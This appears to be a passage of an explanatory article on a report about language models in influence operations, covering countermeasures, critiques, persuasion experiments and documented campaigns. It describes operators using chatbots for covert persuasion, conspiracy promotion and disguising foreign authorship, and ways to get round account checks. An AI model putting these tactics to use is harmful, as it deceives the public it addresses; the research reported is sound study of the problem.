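Proof of personhood is a check that a human runs an account. A platform could ask new users for a live video, or test accounts at random or when they post unusually often. Goldstein and colleagues had in mind accounts on which a bot posts harmless AI-written remarks every few hours to make them look real, while the operator logs in only occasionally to add political messages. Regular checks would disrupt this tactic, but a well-funded organisation could hire people to pass them. The checks would also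 threaten the anonymity of users with good reasons to hide their names, and an account that passed might seem more credible than before. Cyborg propaganda, in which volunteers post an AI's messages, gets round the checks altogether because the volunteers are real people.

A provenance standard authenticates the content rather than the account. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, had proposed a signed record of who made a file, when, and how they edited it. This suits photographs better than text, which loses the record as soon as someone copies and pastes it. "Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" says that tracking text properly might require changes to the basic protocols of the internet.

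The EU's code reflects the same difficulty. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally asks providers to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. But Freshfields notes an exception for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Longer text therefore relies on the watermark alone, and very short text needs neither.

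The EU also requires visible labels. According to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the rules that apply from 2 August cover deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. People must also know when they are interacting with an AI system, so a propaganda chatbot that posed as a human would break the law. The rules are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, but they may have more effect on marketing agencies that run campaigns for clients, since regulators can find and penalise them.

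### Media literacy and distrust

Goldstein and colleagues cited some evidence that teaching people to judge what they read could work. A 2020 study by Andrew Guess and others found that such training helped people in the United States and India distinguish mainstream from false news. But some courses taught people to spot fake accounts by their repetitive posts or lack of personal detail, signs that language models can easily avoid. Goldstein and colleagues thought it better to teach people to check facts and recognise slanted writing, whoever or whatever produced it. This would help less against campaigns that only try to crowd out genuine news.

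The report's main concern about warning people of AI-generated text was that they would come to distrust everything. If any account might be a bot, readers have an excuse to dismiss whoever disagrees with them. An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2019), which the report cites in its discussion of labels, suggests how this could happen. People trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles equally whether they were told that all were written by humans or that all were generated by AI. When told that the profiles were a mixture, they put less trust in the ones they believed were AI-generated. A general warning about AI puts readers in much the same position, because they have to guess which texts it applies to.

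Some propagandists want this distrust. In October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* described "perception hacking", in which foreign governments use social media to cast doubt on an election, sometimes by promoting claims of interference that never happened. An exaggerated public warning could help them cast that doubt.

### Combining measures

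Goldstein and colleagues concluded that no measure passed all four tests. By their assessments, closing security holes comes closest, because a developer can do it alone and they saw no obvious downside. But it does nothing about models that anyone can download. The measures with the greatest potential impact, such as making most models' output detectable, need competing companies or governments to act together. Few measures would stop a wealthy state from building its own model.

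The report therefore argued for using several measures at once. Some of the measures depend on each other. A watermark is of little use to a platform without a detector, and a provider's stored output helps only if platforms send the provider posts to compare with it.

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" also calls for measures that address the demand for misleading content as well as the supply. People rarely seek out misinformation, but checking a claim takes time and correcting a friend can be unpleasant, while sharing a false story can be entertaining or raise someone's standing in a political group. AI tools that quickly show a claim's source and context could make checking easier, although people may prefer tools that confirm what they already think. If the demand remains, propagandists can meet it without AI, as they did before language models existed.

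## How the report was received, and how its expectations have fared

Early press coverage focused on the most drastic of the report's fourteen measures. Vice presented it as a company demand in its headline, *OpenAI Proposes Government Restrict AI Chips to Prevent Propaganda Explosion*, although the report endorsed no measure. The article noted that OpenAI did not explicitly endorse any of them, and quoted the researchers' warning that export controls on hardware are "a blunt instrument". Vice also wrote that there was no recorded case of a language model being used to spread disinformation, but at least one was recorded within the year.

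In January 2023, Platformer's *Can 'radioactive data' save the internet from AI's influence?* called one of the report's proposals "smart": AI developers would let platforms check suspicious posts against stored output. It told readers who thought another proposal, seeding the web with radioactive data, was "bonkers" that they were "not alone". The report also expressed serious doubts about radioactive data. Platformer still concluded that some heavy-handed measures might prove necessary.

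A week after publication, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a review. Three of them had attended the 2021 workshop, so this was a friendly reading. They thought the report neither alarmist nor too hopeful, and wanted researchers to extend its cost model to the public, who also spend effort on finding and judging information. Their main criticism was that it included too little about how AI could help defenders. For example, language models could help moderators find misleading posts, which would raise the propagandist's costs, or give readers context when they come across a claim. The report did list AI tools for readers among its measures, but its cost calculation covers only what the operator saves by using a model, and leaves out any costs that defenders' models might impose on the operator.

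### The dispute over supply and demand

Some researchers raised a more fundamental objection, doubting that cheap text mattered much. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, cited the report and accepted its claims that generative AI makes disinformation much cheaper to create and may help operators sound less foreign. But they argued that getting a message into people's feeds costs far more than writing it, and that AI does not reduce that cost.

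Kapoor and Narayanan's example was a hoax from May 2023, in which an AI-generated picture appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The picture was poor, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the story. It still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan attributed this to the account that posted the picture, which had a blue check mark and looked like a news organisation, and to the verified accounts with large followings that shared it. An old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect.

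*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) added that a larger supply of misinformation would change little because demand is limited. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, does most of the reading and already finds as much as it wants. Higher-quality misinformation would also have little effect, because most people would never see it and AI can improve reliable news as well. Since reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance between them. The paper relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and did not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

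The demand argument applies best to campaigns that publish false stories and wait for readers, and less well to other operations the report covers. A campaign that floods a hashtag to bury a story doesn't need anyone to want its posts, and officials have to deal with comments on a proposed rule whether they want them or not. Simon and colleagues also set aside the possibility that chatbots could befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". The report included personal chatbots among the new tactics it predicted.

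The report did discuss distribution and demand, alongside its countermeasures. But most of its expectations rested on text becoming cheaper to produce, and the objection applies to those expectations.

Josh Goldstein, the report's first author, has since offered a partial answer. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues point out that operators can use the money they save on writing to pay for fake accounts and convincing news websites. How much this matters depends on the campaign's size. Musser estimates a saving of $3 million on ten million tweets, which would give a large operator a useful budget for distribution, but at the same rate a campaign of 10,000 posts would save only about $3,000. The two sides agree on much of the remedy. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues expect detecting fake accounts and websites to become more important, and this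 works whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

The critics have returned to the argument twice, including in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). It reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay concluded that the large effects of AI many people had predicted did not happen, and that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. They also cited evidence that votes are hard to change by any means. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on votes in US general elections.

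By September 2026 the objection had narrowed. In 2023 Simon and colleagues had said it was unproven that AI could make messages more persuasive by personalising them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI systems can persuade people, but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder.

### Experiments on persuasion

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the GPT-3 experiment that the 2023 report relied on. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three new articles.

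In a December 2021 survey, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of six topics and said how far they agreed with the main claim on each topic. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Respondents also gave their views on the other four claims without reading anything about them, and these answers provided the baseline.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
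|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts edited by a fluent speaker | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

With a little human help, GPT-3 therefore matched the professionals. The last row probably overstates the model's performance, because the researchers chose the best articles by their results in the survey itself, which a propagandist could not know in advance. The experiment also measured agreement straight after people read an article the researchers gave them, so it does not show how many would have found the article themselves or still believed it a month later.

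Models have improved greatly since then, and the newer experiments mostly test conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned more if they did well against the AI. The AI still moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate test it raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers did.

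The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI may therefore give propagandists an advantage in long conversations that it doesn't give them in short social media posts, where AI and people write about the same amount.

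The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They found that chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on how they were instructed. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory, and a later correction undid the increase in belief. This gives some support to the report's proposal to make models more fact-sensitive, at least where the propaganda is false and the operator can't change the model's instructions.

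Most of the effect of a single conversation also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

All of these participants had agreed to take part, and few people would let a stranger argue with them about policy for 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.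 The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. The poor response to the paid advertisement in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* also suggests this.

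The covert experiment is still only a partial test of the 2023 report's expectations. It involved an assistant that people were using for other purposes, and most propagandists don't control such an assistant. The report's expectations concerned operators who pose as ordinary social media users and start political arguments themselves. These operators wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up, but they would have to find people willing to keep replying.

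### AI in real campaigns

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the results of these experiments have not carried over to the real world. Tadepalli asks why there is no sign of a superhuman persuader working if every campaign and intelligence agency can use one. The operations in published cases often use AI, but mostly for less ambitious tasks than persuading people one by one.

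The most detailed case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared its articles from before and after it adopted a language model. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copying stopped and parts of the operators' instructions appeared in published articles, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use.

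Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even measured against the site's busier months before the change, and the range of topics widened. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Both sets were persuasive, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The researchers could not rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

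These results support the report's expectation that campaigns would grow, though the reason differs slightly from the one in its cost calculation. DC Weekly had been copying articles, which was already very cheap, rather than paying people to write original ones. The model let the operators reword the articles and give them a chosen slant, so they could use mainstream stories as well as partisan ones.

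Most of this material was probably background for a smaller number of invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. Here cheap text did help with distribution, because it made the site look like a working newspaper. But people shared the invented story rather than the filler, and the study doesn't show how much the filler contributed to the story's success.

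OpenAI's 2026 disclosures cover a wider range of uses. The table describes two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June and a Russian one that it reported in August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Campaign | Likely operators | What ChatGPT did | What was done without it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | A private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Comments and comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills; login code; work reports | Posting from fake American accounts on X, with links to real news | Little or no engagement |
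| "Tech and Tariffs" | People in China, possibly linked to the police | Short comments in several languages; cartoons attacking US policy | Running the X accounts; false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | People in Russia | Posts and replies promoting a sham think tank; logos; summaries | A website of mostly copied articles and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia | Few views per post; related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |

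In the Russian case, ChatGPT wrote none of the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. Like the fake Latin American research centre that OpenAI exposed in October, the operation focused on looking like a real institution and used AI in a supporting role.

The Chinese operators also planned distribution carefully. One of the work reports they gave ChatGPT to edit recommended Facebook accounts with believable everyday lives, a mixture of ordinary posts and paid advertisements, and spare accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the difficult part. But the operators also used ChatGPT to help automate their accounts, which suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan went too far in 2023 when they wrote that AI does nothing to reduce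 the cost of distribution. Even so, almost nobody responded to the operators' posts.

These cases seem to support some of the report's other expectations. The Chinese company is one of the firms for hire that the report expected to become more important. The Russian operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written their posts, a use the report foresaw for people working in a foreign language. When they didn't use ChatGPT, their wording revealed their origin. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages.

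These cases show less sign of new kinds of propagandist, since the operators had links to Russia or China, countries with a history of covert campaigns. The cases also don't include chatbots that argue with people at length. The closest example is a set of replies to Substack users, which usually included a request to follow the institute's channel.

The expectation that AI would make propaganda harder to discover has held up poorly wherever operators used a model that someone else monitored. OpenAI's investigation of a few AI-generated posts uncovered the whole Burke Institute operation. DC Weekly's operators left their instructions to the model in their articles. Varied wording may well have hidden these campaigns from investigators who were looking for copypasta, but using AI also created new evidence.

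OpenAI's record is incomplete, however, because a provider can report only on the users it catches. Careful operators are less likely to appear in it, and those who run their own models may not appear at all. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the two Chinese groups chose an American model. The company also has a stake in the subject, since it depends on data centres and one of the campaigns targeted it. Its cases are good evidence of how some operators work, but much weaker evidence of how many campaigns use AI or how far the most successful ones reach.
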